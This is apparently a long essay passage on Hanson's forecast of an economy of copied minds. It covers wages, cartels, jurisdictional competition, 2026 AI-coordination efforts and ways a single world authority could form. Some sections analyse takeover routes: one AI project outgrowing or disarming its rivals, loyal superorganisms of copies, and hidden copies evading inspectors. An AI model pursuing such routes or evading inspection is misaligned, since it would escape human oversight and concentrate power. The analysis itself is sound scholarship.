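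| Number of clans | Price per hour | Lawyers at work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6.00 | 17,200 |
| 2 | $3.00 | 48,700 |
| 5 | $2.31 | 72,200 |
| 10 | $2.14 | 80,600 |
| 1,000 | $2.00 | 89,400 |

If the clans undercut one another's prices instead, two identical clans are enough to bring the price down to $2.

Ten clans could agree to charge $6. Each would run about 1,720 lawyers and make $6,900 an hour. But if one of them charged $5.90 and could get enough computers, it could take over the whole trade and make ten times as much. Outsiders would also have a reason to enter, since a new clan that spent $300,000 on training and won an equal share of the work would recover that cost in two days.

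A cartel of the best clans would gain little if others were nearly as good. Hanson estimates on Overcoming Bias that the best clan would be 5 percent more productive than the third best. If the top two clans cooperate and the third will work for $2, the best can charge about $2.10, compared with $2.06 if it competes with the second. He calculates that cooperation would give workers in both top clans an extra ten minutes of leisure a day.

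A cartel would therefore have to include almost every capable clan. AI companies might find such a cartel easier to form because there are fewer of them. In Du's data on AI prices, the market was about as concentrated as one with five equal firms. In the table, five equal firms would keep the price 15 percent above running cost.

### Competition between jurisdictions

Local laws, taxes and worker cartels become harder to maintain when employers can buy work from places without them. Hanson told io9 that if most places were slow to accept ems, the em economy would grow in the few that welcomed them, and those places would soon dominate the world. He expected that the most likely regulations would be those that make a place more competitive, such as patent rules that encourage innovation. Bostrom and colleagues worry that similar competition could weaken laws that protect digital workers from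 mistreatment.

Suppose a country that allows free copying starts with 1 percent of world output and doubles its output every year. The rest of the world restricts copying and grows by 10 percent a year. The time the country needs to overtake the rest is

T = ln(99) / ln(2/1.1) = 7.7 years

If it doubles every month, it needs less than seven months. If the restricting countries grow by 50 percent a year despite their rules, it needs 16 years.

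Being overtaken doesn't by itself lower anyone's pay. After 7.7 years, the restricting countries produce about twice as much as they did at the start, and their lawyers can still earn $15 an hour if clients can't hire cheaper ones. Pay falls only if their workers face foreign competition through remote hiring, trade or migration, or if the faster-growing country uses force.

Remote hiring is probably the hardest to stop, because a client can send a contract abroad in seconds and pay $2 an hour for the work. A government could charge a duty of $13 an hour, but only on purchases it knew about.

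Goods are easier to inspect, but cheap labour goes into making them too. Suppose a machine costs $100 to make at home, including four hours of digital work at $15 an hour. A foreign factory that pays $2 an hour for the same work can make it for $48. A 25 percent tariff raises the price only to $60, and protecting the domestic manufacturer would take a tariff of 108 percent. People who buy the machine and don't compete with its makers would be better off without the tariff.

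Uploads could migrate over ordinary communication lines, as Hanson noted, so border guards would be little use. But an upload still needs a computer to run on when it arrives, and if inspectors can enforce a cap on domestic copies, they can enforce it on immigrants too.

A country that produced most of the world's output might force others to open their markets or give up land. For the first few years, however, the countries with restrictions would be far stronger and could threaten that country instead.

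The restricting countries would also have great economic power at first. They could refuse to buy anything made by workers paid less than $15 an hour, and exporters that didn't comply would lose almost all their customers. They could also refuse to sell chips and machine tools to the permissive country, which might then be unable to double its output every year. If it grew at that pace anyway, the restricting countries would still have 90 percent of world output after four years, but only 7 percent after twelve. They would need to act together to use their power while they had it, but any one of them could profit by quietly buying work at $2 an hour while the others kept their barriers up.

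## Why forecasters treat weak world coordination as the default

Countries that restrict copying could hold out against a permissive rival if enough of them acted together for long enough. In his forecast, Hanson assumes they won't and treats this as the default. "Default" could mean what happens if nobody makes a special effort to prevent it, what is most likely to happen, or what is easiest to analyse.

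A forecast of what happens without special effort can differ from a forecast of what is likely to happen. Suppose pay has an 80 percent chance of falling to running cost if nobody tries to stop it, and governments have a 60 percent chance of stopping it. A forecast that pay will fall to running cost then describes a world without special effort quite well, but the chance that pay falls that far is 0.8 × 0.4, or 32 percent.

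### What Hanson claims

In a passage from *The Age of Em* that Econlib reprinted, Hanson writes that he looks first for what is likely "if no special effort is made to avoid it", and only later for what he might prefer or want to warn against. He argues that it is hard to say which way to push the future without some idea of where it is going. Because such a forecast assumes no special effort, a successful effort to avoid the outcome wouldn't refute it.

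Hanson told io9 that he assumed little regulation because it made the analysis easier. In a conference talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) gave two more reasons: economists make their most reliable predictions with supply and demand, and they use it as a reference point for judging regulations. He added that he was not ruling out regulation or concentrations of power. This approach is reasonable because the effect of a tax or a cap on copies is much easier to calculate once the outcome without it is known, but it gives no reason to think that governments will leave copying alone.

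Hanson also makes claims about what is likely. In the same talk, he called the fall in human wages "a very robust prediction that only very draconian intervention globally could stop". In the book, he warns readers not to overestimate their ability to influence the future, and he assumes that social systems will mostly fail to prevent outcomes many people would regret, such as humans losing the ability to earn wages. Hanson thinks a taboo discourages people from discussing such failures except to scare others into trying harder. Discussing them is useful because people who plan for the future need to know what failure would look like. The likelihood of failure is a separate question, and Hanson's answer depends on how hard it would be to control copying.

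### Why partial control might fail

Selection occurs whenever minds differ in ways that affect how many copies they leave. Hanson concludes that stopping it would require controlling almost all reproduction worldwide by force. He doubts that weaker measures would even partly work, because limits on copying favour whoever can get around them. Allotting copies according to political power would favour minds that are good at gaining and keeping it.

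Suppose a ban leaves 1,000 hidden copies, which double every month. Each month, inspectors then find and shut down 60 percent of the ordinary copies, but only 10 percent of a small group that hides better.

| Month | Ordinary hidden copies | Skilled hiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 406 | 105 | 511 |
| 8 | 166 | 1,102 | 1,268 |
| 12 | 68 | 11,568 | 11,636 |

For four months the ban seems to be working, but by the end of the year almost all the hidden copies descend from the ten that inspectors were worst at finding.

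The hidden copies would need computers, though, and 11,636 computers at $22,000 each would cost about $256 million. A buyer on that scale is easier to notice than someone with ten machines, at least while a few factories make most of the chips. Once powerful computers are common, inspectors would have to look in many more places, which is the reason for the earlier worry on Hanson's blog about inspecting every object that might contain a computer. People might reasonably decide that such surveillance is worse than low wages.

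A cap on the number of workers can protect wages despite more evasion than Hanson's argument about selection suggests. If a government caps the number of contract lawyers at 10,000 and another 1,000 work illegally, pay falls only from $8.62 an hour to $8.09. This works only if evasion stays small, which is difficult to ensure because every illegal copy earns several times its running cost and can pay for more copies.

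### Competition's long record

Hanson also relies on history. In *Robin Hanson on Distant Futures and Aliens*, he told the podcast host David Wright that competition has been a robust feature of life so far and will probably remain strong for a long time. He considers it one of the most reliable tools for predicting strange future worlds, though he allows that competition could become more limited.

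The long history of weak world coordination is weaker evidence than its length suggests, because for most of that time nobody could have organised the whole world. Assadi notes that Stone Age people had no means of jointly choosing between foraging and farming, so the spread of farming shows little about what societies with instant communication could do. Coordination has also grown over time. Hanson himself told Wright that humans added language, law and government to competition, and that capable agents of the future will want to keep them.

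The Overcoming Bias post *Dangers of Competent Governance* argues that governments have come to manage far more of life, and on a larger scale, over the past few centuries, plausibly because governance became more competent relative to competition. Even in earlier times, places with severe coordination problems, such as managing large irrigation works in ancient Egypt and China, tended to have more governance. So a serious enough problem may lead people to create new institutions. But the larger organisations still compete with one another, and restricting copying worldwide would require agreement among nearly 200 states, or at least among those able to run large numbers of computers.

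Assadi offers a way to put a number on this. He names three conditions that could stop competition from deciding the future:

- a world government;
- strong coordination among independent powers;
- a defensive advantage so great that each place can ignore its rivals.

If competition would decide the future whenever all three conditions fail, the chance of a competitive future is at least the chance that all three fail. Someone who gives each condition a 50 percent chance, assuming the others have failed, should put the chance of a competitive future at 12.5 percent or more. To get below 1 percent, they would have to give each condition a chance of about 78 percent. This is a good reason not to dismiss a competitive future, but it doesn't make such a future the most likely one.

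The third condition would not be enough to keep wages above subsistence, because a country that no rival could invade would still have to stop remote hiring.

### Bans that partly worked

People do make special efforts when they can see what is at stake. Chemists warned in 1974 that chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer. Researchers reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to phase out the chemicals. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and use of the chemicals fell by about 99 percent. The treaty restricted trade with countries outside it, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for substitutes.

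Some producers cheated anyway. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again. The cheating did limited damage because the cheats' output did not double every month and because anyone could detect the emissions by sampling the air. There would be no similar way to detect a digital lawyer working in an ordinary data centre.

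Efforts to limit nuclear weapons have been less successful. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. More than 60 years later there are nine, and the world's stockpile has fallen from a peak of about 70,000 warheads to about 12,000. Keeping the number to nine is a considerable achievement, but nine countries that allowed free copying could supply cheap digital labour to everyone else, unless the others blocked the trade.

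Human cloning is the closest biological parallel to copying digital workers. Many governments forbid it, no binding world treaty does, and nobody is known to have cloned a person. But a cloned baby takes two decades to become an adult and there is little money in making one, while a digital lawyer could start work immediately and earn $38 an hour more than it costs to run.

Whether weak coordination is a plausible assumption also depends on how fast wages fall. In the earlier example, where digital lawyers triple in number each year, human pay reaches $2 about 4.3 years after it has fallen by an alarming third. That is more than twice the two years between the discovery of the ozone hole and a treaty. If the digital lawyers doubled every month, the same fall would take less than seven months. Weak coordination is therefore a much more plausible assumption for Hanson's emulation economy than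 for a build-out at the pace of today's chip industry.

### Regulators who imitate one another

Some of the best evidence against the assumption of weak coordination comes from Hanson himself. If nations compete, then when one country regulates something too heavily, others should be keener to adopt it. Overcoming Bias' *The World Forager Elite* observes that this often doesn't happen. Most countries copied American rules on aircraft and radio spectrum, even though Hanson considers those rules bad. Many people expected China to defy the consensus against human cloning, but it did not.

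Hanson's explanation is that elites around the world talk to one another and form a consensus. He compares this to a band of foragers who settle a dispute by gossiping until they agree. Officials are then afraid to depart from the consensus, because a regulator who does what everyone else does gets less blame when something goes wrong. One of his examples is the 2020 pandemic, when health authorities that had planned to treat the virus like earlier ones quickly switched to lockdowns and masks.

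If the same elites came to see unlimited copying as disreputable, many countries might restrict it without a treaty or a world government, including some that stood to profit from it. Hanson also reports the economist John Nye's suggestion that the first few nations able to use a new technology may set rules that later ones are reluctant to defy. Few countries can build large data centres today, so their early rules on copying might spread in the same way.

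But the consensus is looser than the post suggests. Sweden kept much of its society open in 2020, and France has long relied on nuclear power while many other countries avoided it. One reader thought regulation follows disasters, when politicians feel pressure to prevent a repeat. If so, the consensus on copying might form only after wages fall.

Hanson suggests that the forager values behind this system could decline in an age of emulations. But that decline can't explain why regulators would fail to act at the start, because they would make the crucial decisions while humans were still rich and in charge. Emulations would become numerous and poor only if those decisions failed to limit copying.

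### Efforts at coordination in 2026

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which 1,224 of them signed, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. The letter does not commit anyone to using those tools to slow down. Fortune (2026) described its wording as careful and slightly vague.

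Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that AI developers increasingly agreed a slowdown might be necessary, but none could slow down alone without losing ground to rivals. Clans of digital lawyers would face the same problem if they tried to limit copying.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed three steps toward stronger coordination. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". Anthropic committed itself only to the first step.

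In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined possible legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that the proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic.

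Even if Congress adopted all of this, companies could run as many copies of an approved model as they liked. Pacing would delay models that can do every job, and so delay the fall in wages. But if companies used less hardware for training, they could use more to run existing models, so pay might fall faster in the jobs those models can already do.

The White House preferred voluntary promises. In September, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It creates no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism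 and "police yourselves".

Existing government powers had a more immediate effect. Fortune reported that Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and restrict access to it. So a government can stop a company from offering copies of a particular model, at least for a time. But rivals could still sell copies of other models, so such restrictions are far from limiting the total number of digital workers.

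Talks between the United States and China produced less. The two governments agreed in September to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that at a meeting in Shenzhen in November, Xi Jinping called for cooperation to keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI.

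The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work. Even if both armies honour the understanding, it places no limit on civilian digital workers.

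To limit copying, every country with enough computers to run many copies would have to agree on a maximum number, count the copies and penalize anyone who exceeded it. Amodei's embedded evaluators come closest to a way of counting, since people with employee-like access could in principle check how many copies a company runs. They would not see copies run by other companies or governments.

The efforts of 2026 are evidence against a forecast in which nobody tries to coordinate, but they give little reason to expect success at anything as demanding as a worldwide cap. They are also an imperfect test, because they aimed mainly to keep AI safe and under control, and governments have not yet faced large numbers of voters whose pay has collapsed because of digital workers.

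## How a single world authority could form and limit copying

A worldwide cap on copying would be much easier to enforce if no country could refuse it. An authority with power over the whole world wouldn't have to persuade nearly 200 governments, and clients couldn't buy cheaper work from a country that allowed more copying.

Such an authority would be what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single top-level decision-maker that no rival can threaten. A government of the whole Earth wouldn't qualify if independent space colonies were feasible.

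A singleton could be almost invisible. For example, a superintelligent machine might enforce only a few background rules and otherwise let people pursue their own conflicting aims.

Shared norms could also be enough to limit copying. Bostrom imagines a moral code that tells its followers to favour others who follow it, so that once enough people have joined, everyone else gains by joining. Among digital lawyers, such a code might forbid dealing with any clan that exceeds an agreed number of copies. A clan that broke the code could sell only to other rule-breakers, among whom unlimited copying would already have brought the price of an hour's work down to $2.

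This works only if people can tell who is breaking the code. Assadi describes how the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, prevented overfishing in the 1970s without any outside authority. They limited licences, drew lots for numbered fishing spots and moved along one spot each day. Anyone who took another fisher's spot would be caught when that fisher arrived. A hidden copy of a lawyer would be harder to detect because it wouldn't take up a place that someone else was waiting to use.

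### One project far ahead

The fastest route to a single world authority is for one project to develop a powerful form of AI before anyone else, use it to outgrow or disarm its rivals, and then stop them from catching up.

The advantage depends on how fast the leader grows. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite about four months before the United States launched its own. If two rivals each double their output every year, a four-month lead makes the leader 1.3 times as large as the other. If they double every month, the same lead makes the leader 16 times as large.

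A country could also pull ahead because growth speeds up there first. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1 percent of world output to about 15 percent, and that a similar jump might take China or the United States from 15 percent to 95 percent. If the leader doubled its output every year while everyone else grew by 10 percent a year, the rise to 95 percent would take a little under eight years. If its output doubled every month, the rise would take about seven months.

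Economic dominance might not be enough to form a single world authority. North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output, but its nuclear weapons and artillery give it far more influence than its economy alone would. A leader must also be willing to use its advantage. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years but did not stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb.

### Hanson's case for many competitors

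*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) distinguishes futures in which one AI controls everything from those in which many AIs reach a fairly stable balance. *Superintelligence 17* calls Hanson perhaps the loudest proponent of the view that many competitors are more likely.

Hanson set out his reasons in a debate with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that began in 2008. Yudkowsky thought a single AI might improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. Hanson replied that ability depends mostly on a large stock of specialised knowledge and tools, which many groups build up through small improvements. He thought no single project was likely to discover a design that improved everything at once. A leading project would also have to trade with other groups, and its ideas would leak out as they imitated it. So he expected growth to speed up across much of the economy instead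 of inside one laboratory.

Britain's history supports Hanson to some extent, since other countries copied its industry and Britain never came to rule the world. But a project whose AI could do all its research and build all its equipment would depend much less on trade and could keep its discoveries secret.

So far AI looks more like Hanson's picture. There are several strong rivals, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the feedback from better AI to faster research was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. This is weak evidence about what would happen once the feedback became strong enough.

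Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, also reject the idea of one giant mind that absorbs all cognition, and look to earlier evolutionary transitions as a guide. But a singleton need not be a single mind, since intelligence could stay spread among billions of AIs that all live under one authority.

### A second leap after a competitive period

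The world could also unite after a period of competition. A commenter on *Superintelligence 17* pointed out that if emulations arrived first and many clans competed, AI research would continue, so the competition might not last long. Emulated researchers could develop an AI far more capable than any emulation, and whoever had it first might gain a decisive lead, even though nobody had gained one from emulation.

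Fast minds could make such a lead very valuable. A lead of one calendar month feels like 83 years to researchers running at a thousand times human speed.

Low pay might delay the second leap. Another commenter suggested that population growth and redistribution could leave nobody with enough spare capital to fund difficult AI research. That seems unlikely while hardware owners and landowners collect the income that workers have lost. By this route, though, a singleton would arrive only after copying had pushed pay down, so it could end a Malthusian period but would come too late to prevent one.

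### Unification by treaty

Governments might voluntarily hand power to a world authority if the problems they couldn't solve separately became serious enough. Bostrom thinks a catastrophe could speed this up, since both the League of Nations and the United Nations followed world wars.

International bodies have little power to compel anyone. Assadi's example is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries obtain civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it finds are trying to build weapons. If such bodies could impose their decisions by force, they would amount to a world government. Assadi adds that unity might come from an unexpected source. In AD 600, someone predicting who would rule the Middle East and North Africa would probably have considered the Persian and Byzantine empires and missed the rise of Islam.

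Governments could make a treaty more credible by leaving large deposits that they would lose if they broke it. Suppose a treaty caps the number of contract lawyers at 10,000, and one country secretly runs another 1,000 around the clock. If each brings in $8.09 an hour and costs $2 an hour to run, the country gains about $53 million a year. If inspectors have a 1 in 10 chance of catching it each year, the deposit must be more than about $530 million for cheating to lose money on average.

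Rivals might also build robots together to enforce the agreement, but each side would have to trust that the other had not tampered with them. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write software that appeared to inspect nuclear warheads correctly but secretly gave false results. The winning program could make an object with very little nuclear material pass as a warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

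Bostrom describes a more violent path to the same result. If minds could prove that they had permanently committed themselves to an alliance, rival coalitions might bargain for members during a war. The winning alliance could then never split, so it would in effect be a singleton.

### Groups of loyal copies

One route to a single world authority starts with the same cheap copying that drives wages down. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favour superorganisms, which are groups of related emulations whose members are willing to die for the group's shared aims.

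Such a group can save an emulated lawyer's state when she is rested and alert, run a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman estimates that this could raise output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. The group can also try a new teaching method on thousands of copies and keep only the best. An emulation that cared about its own survival would try to escape this treatment.

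When wages are at subsistence, a group with even a small advantage can drive out its competitors. Suppose an ordinary digital lawyer costs $2 an hour to run, and a loyal copy costs the same but does 20 percent more work. The loyal group keeps adding copies until an ordinary hour's work sells for $1.67. A loyal copy then earns about $2 an hour and still covers its costs, but an ordinary lawyer can no longer pay for its hardware. If wages were well above running cost, ordinary lawyers could survive the same disadvantage.

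Shulman then considers competition between countries. He imagines a war in which striking first destroys the enemy but retaliation kills 90 percent of the attacker's population. People who value their own lives would see this as a disaster, but a superorganism could replace the lost copies using new hardware and might accept the loss.

Superorganisms could also unite peacefully, because their members' loyalties would be easier to check. Each side would supply copies to a joint inspection team, running inside a program that everyone could examine. Any member of the team could independently warn the world of a violation. To keep the inspectors from carrying military secrets home, they could send only short public messages and would regularly return to an earlier saved state. Shulman suggests that many superorganisms could combine into a singleton this way, and that they would have good reason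 to, because competition would otherwise push each to try ever riskier changes to its members' minds.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that shared values have seldom held large groups together. Teams and firms share values more closely than nations do, and checking for disagreement takes more effort as a group grows. If every worker is a short-lived copy of one original, the group may also lose much of what its specialists learn, because there may be no known way to merge their minds afterwards.

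Hanson thinks property rights and contracts could secure most of the same benefits more cheaply. Before a copy is made, an emulation could agree that the copy's life will end when its money runs out. This assumes that someone can enforce the agreement, and loyalty would make enforcement easier. Hanson accepts that all the workers in one line of work may be copies of the same highly trained emulation, and that this would make it easier for them to cooperate. But cooperation within one line of work is much more limited than one group running the world. Shulman's argument gives good reason to expect large, loyal organisations, but much less reason to expect that there would be only one.

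### What a singleton would have to do

A singleton could afford limits that a single country could not, because it could accept slower growth indefinitely without any rival overtaking it.

To keep pay up, it would have to do three things:

- **Count minds.** It would have to decide what counts as a mind, and whether a copy running at a thousandth of human speed counts as one mind or a thousandth of one.
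- **License hardware.** Controlling the supply of chips would limit the number of copies that could run.
- **Detect hidden copying.** It would have to check what the licensed computers were running and look for unlicensed ones.

Licensing hardware wouldn't be enough to limit copying, because software improves. Suppose the singleton licenses enough computers for 10,000 lawyers, which keeps the price at $8.62 an hour, and each year better software halves the computing power a lawyer needs. After three years the same machines can run 80,000 lawyers, and the price falls to about $2.15.

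Inspection could be very thorough. Shulman suggests that a government staffed by copies could assign a copy to watch each of the other residents. With a cap of 10,000 lawyers, each earning $6.62 an hour above running cost, a monitor for each lawyer would cost $2 an hour and leave $4.62, so the lawyers' extra earnings could pay for enforcing the cap. Shulman acknowledges that the same system could enforce a permanent dictatorship.

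Bostrom argues that instead of banning the kinds of mind that threaten to crowd out everyone else, it would be more efficient to tax them and subsidise the kinds people value. Productive but joyless minds could keep doing useful work as long as they didn't take over the others' resources. A singleton could also let wages fall and support everyone from a worldwide tax on land and capital, but this would raise living standards only if the singleton also limited the number of claimants.

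### Why it might prefer a vast, poor population

A singleton with the power to limit copying would still need a reason to use it. *Superintelligence 17* discusses what level of population would be best in the long run, and some moral theories favour a very large one. If the value of a society is the total welfare of its members, a huge population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller, happier one. Philosophers call this the repugnant conclusion.

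Suppose a singleton has $200,000 an hour to spend on digital minds that each cost at least $2 an hour to run. Each time it multiplies spending on a mind by about 2.7, that mind's welfare rises by one unit. The best number of minds to run then depends on how good life is at $2 an hour.

| Spending per mind per hour | Number of minds | Total welfare if life at $2 is worth 0 | Total welfare if life at $2 is worth 1 |
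|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| $5.44 | 36,800 | 36,800 | 73,600 |
| $20 | 10,000 | 23,000 | 33,000 |

If life at subsistence is barely worth living, total welfare is highest when each mind gets $5.44. If life at subsistence is fairly pleasant, as Hanson expects for emulations in luxurious virtual surroundings, total welfare is highest when everyone lives at subsistence. So a singleton that cared a great deal about its citizens might still choose the population that unlimited copying would produce.

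A selfish singleton might restrict copying without helping the workers. If it owned all the digital lawyers, it could charge the monopoly price of $6 an hour, keep the extra $4 and leave each lawyer with only its hardware. A superorganism might do the same, since Shulman expects it to limit copying when that is more profitable.

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores a related danger, an unlikely but severe outcome in which human-level AI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. Bostrom also warns that a bad singleton would be harder to correct than a bad state. People can leave a badly run country, learn from its neighbours or watch a rival overtake it, but they could do none of this under a single world authority.

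### Whether time favours unity

Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form. He points to a long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international organisations. A simple calculation seems to support him. If a permanent singleton has a 5 percent chance of forming each century, the chance that the world is still divided after 50 centuries is

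0.95^50 = 0.077

or about 8 percent.

Singletons might also break up. If they do so at a rate of 1 percent per century, each united period lasts 100 centuries on average. If divided periods average 20 centuries, the world is united 100/120 of the time in the long run, or about 83 percent.

These rates are illustrative, and history gives little support for the 5 percent figure. States have existed for roughly 50 centuries, and Assadi notes that none has ever ruled the whole world. That record would have been unlikely if the chance had been 5 percent in every century. Using a rate that high for the future means assuming that new technology, such as AI, better surveillance or reliable lie detection, will make a world state more likely. Bostrom adds that cryptography could instead make central control harder.

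The chance that a singleton forms also depends on whether the rate applies to calendar time or to time as emulations experience it. At 5 percent per calendar century, the chance that one forms during a two-year emulation era is about 0.1 percent. But emulations running a thousand times faster than humans would experience those two years as 20 centuries. If political change sped up as much as their thinking, the chance would be 64 percent.

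### Institutions that never age

AI might make a singleton last much longer than any past empire. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* suggests that AI could interpret and enforce a constitution, as if Americans could ask the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they meant and had to accept the answer. If the rulers were digital minds, they would also never die and leave power to successors with different values.

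If this reduced the chance of a break-up to 0.1 percent per century, the world in the earlier example would be united 98 percent of the time. But the same technology could preserve a divided world. Several powers might each have undying rulers and strong defences, and their machines might enforce a treaty between them. If a permanent division were as likely to form each century as a permanent singleton, each would have a 50 percent chance of being the final outcome.

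Even minds that never die can gradually change as they learn and work together. A singleton could respond by banning experiments, but Bostrom considers a society that never changes undesirable in itself.

### Authority across the stars

Distance is a harder problem. The nearest star system is 4.2 light years away, so a report from there and a reply would take about eight and a half years in total. If a settlement broke the limit on copying and its population doubled every year, it would have grown about 360-fold before the first order to stop arrived. Shulman therefore assumes that a singleton would have to form before people spread through space. If the 5 percent chance per century of one forming applied only to the first five centuries, there would be a 77 percent chance that the world stayed divided permanently.

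An existing singleton could send enforcers along with the settlers. The enforcers could carry the same constitution and fixed goals, and wouldn't need to wait for orders. Bostrom's definition includes agents united by shared values, so distance alone wouldn't necessarily end the singleton. But no central authority could quickly correct a mistake, and settlements that diverged might become rivals before either side knew it.

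Even shared goals could not keep a singleton unified forever. Assadi writes that in tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another completely. Each group could then have its own singleton.

The distance between stars also protects wages from outside competition. A client on Earth would wait about eight and a half years for a reply from a lawyer in even the nearest star system, so hiring a cheaper one there would be impractical. One star system could therefore keep its limit on copying even if its neighbours had none, though it would still have to defend itself if they ran out of room and tried to take its land and energy.

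## Which predictions about an emulation economy depend on subsistence wages

If an authority limited copying, much of Hanson's forecast would still hold. One lawyer's training could still serve thousands of permitted copies, and a city of fast computers would still need cooling. Other predictions, such as long working days, would be in doubt.

Hanson invites this kind of test. In the introduction to *The Age of Em*, he describes his scenario as a simple "baseline" from which to project variations. In the Overcoming Bias post *My Questions For Bryan*, he asks critics to judge his hundreds of forecasts by how well they follow from the scenario, regardless of how likely they think that scenario is.

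### Three assumptions that can fail separately

Hanson's premise combines three assumptions:

- **Copying.** An em or its owner can turn one trained worker into many.
- **Free competition.** Anyone may run copies, and the copies compete for jobs.
- **Subsistence pay.** Copying continues until a worker earns little more than its running cost.

Being able to copy minds does not guarantee free competition. If one clan controls the only mind that can do contract law, it can charge $6 an hour for copies that cost $2 an hour to run. Even with free competition, some workers can earn more than subsistence. While computers are scarce and an hour of a lawyer's work sells for $8.62, a lawyer who owns her computer keeps the $6.62 left after running costs, which would otherwise go to a hardware owner.

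| Prediction | What it rests on | What replaces it if that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve-hour days, little leisure | Subsistence pay, and competition that favours workaholics | Shorter days, if workers keep the extra pay |
| Farmer-like values | Subsistence pay | Values closer to those of rich countries today |
| Little profit in slavery | Subsistence pay | A profit equal to the gap between pay and running cost |
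| Code that saves computing time | Subsistence pay | Code that saves programmers' time, as now |
| Few humans can earn a living | Digital pay below human subsistence | Humans earn what equally able ems earn |
| About 1,000 clans do most work | Free competition | Whoever grants permits decides which clans grow |
| Workers as able as Olympic medallists | Free competition | A wider range of ability |
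| Efficient law and markets | Free competition | Wasteful institutions last longer |
| Output doubles every month | Copying and free competition | Growth depends on how fast the limit on copies rises |
| One training serves many copies | Copying | Every worker trains separately, as humans do |
| Cost proportional to speed | Physics of computing | Most ems run at whichever speed is cheapest |
| Fast ems have tiny bodies | Physics of motion | Fast ems use larger bodies that feel sluggish |
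| Cooling pipes fill half of each city | Physics of heat | More of the city holds computers |

In his chapter summary, Hanson writes that the main point for the rest of the book is that people usually create ems for jobs worth a few times the hardware cost. His predictions about working life and values do depend on this, but those about bodies, speeds and cooling depend on it much less.

### How near is "near subsistence"?

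Hanson expects ems to work perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day. Whether they would need to work that much depends on how far their wages are above subsistence. In his Bayesian Investor review, Peter McCluskey asked whether "near subsistence" means 1 percent above it or 50 percent.

At a running cost of $2 an hour, an em pays $48 a day. If it works 12 hours a day, its subsistence wage is $4 an hour. McCluskey's percentages in the table are relative to that wage.

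| Pay per hour | Work needed to pay for a 24-hour day |
|---|---|
| $4.00 (subsistence with a 12-hour day) | 12 hours |
| $4.04 (1 percent more) | 11 hours 53 minutes |
| $4.40 (10 percent more) | 10 hours 55 minutes |
| $6.00 (50 percent more) | 8 hours |
| $8.00 (four times running cost) | 6 hours |

An em that earns 1 percent more than subsistence has almost no choice about its hours, while one that earns 50 percent more can live on an eight-hour day. At the top of Hanson's range, where pay is four times running cost, six hours a day is enough. So his forecast of 12-hour days follows from his wage estimate only if pay is in the lower part of that range or clans take a large fraction of it to cover training.

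Hanson's other reason for expecting long hours is that employers will copy people who like to work. In the Overcoming Bias post *Caplan on Age of Em*, he notes that men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, or about 12 hours a day, six days a week. Those men were poor by today's standards, but Hanson also observes that many of the people we most admire today are workaholics. If employers can still choose whom to copy, ems might work long hours even when they could afford not to.

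McCluskey also questioned Hanson's claim that wealth per em will fall greatly. He thought it at least as plausible to describe ems as rich people with high living expenses, and doubted that any objective measure could settle the matter.

### Values and computer code

Hanson bases his forecast of farmer-like values on differences between poor and rich countries. People in poor countries put more weight on conformity, religion, marriage, patriotism and hard work, and less on individualism, tolerance, pleasure and leisure. He thinks farming societies used religion and social pressure to make people accept a way of life that felt unnatural to them. In his view these pressures weaken as people become rich, so he expects ems on subsistence pay to feel them again.

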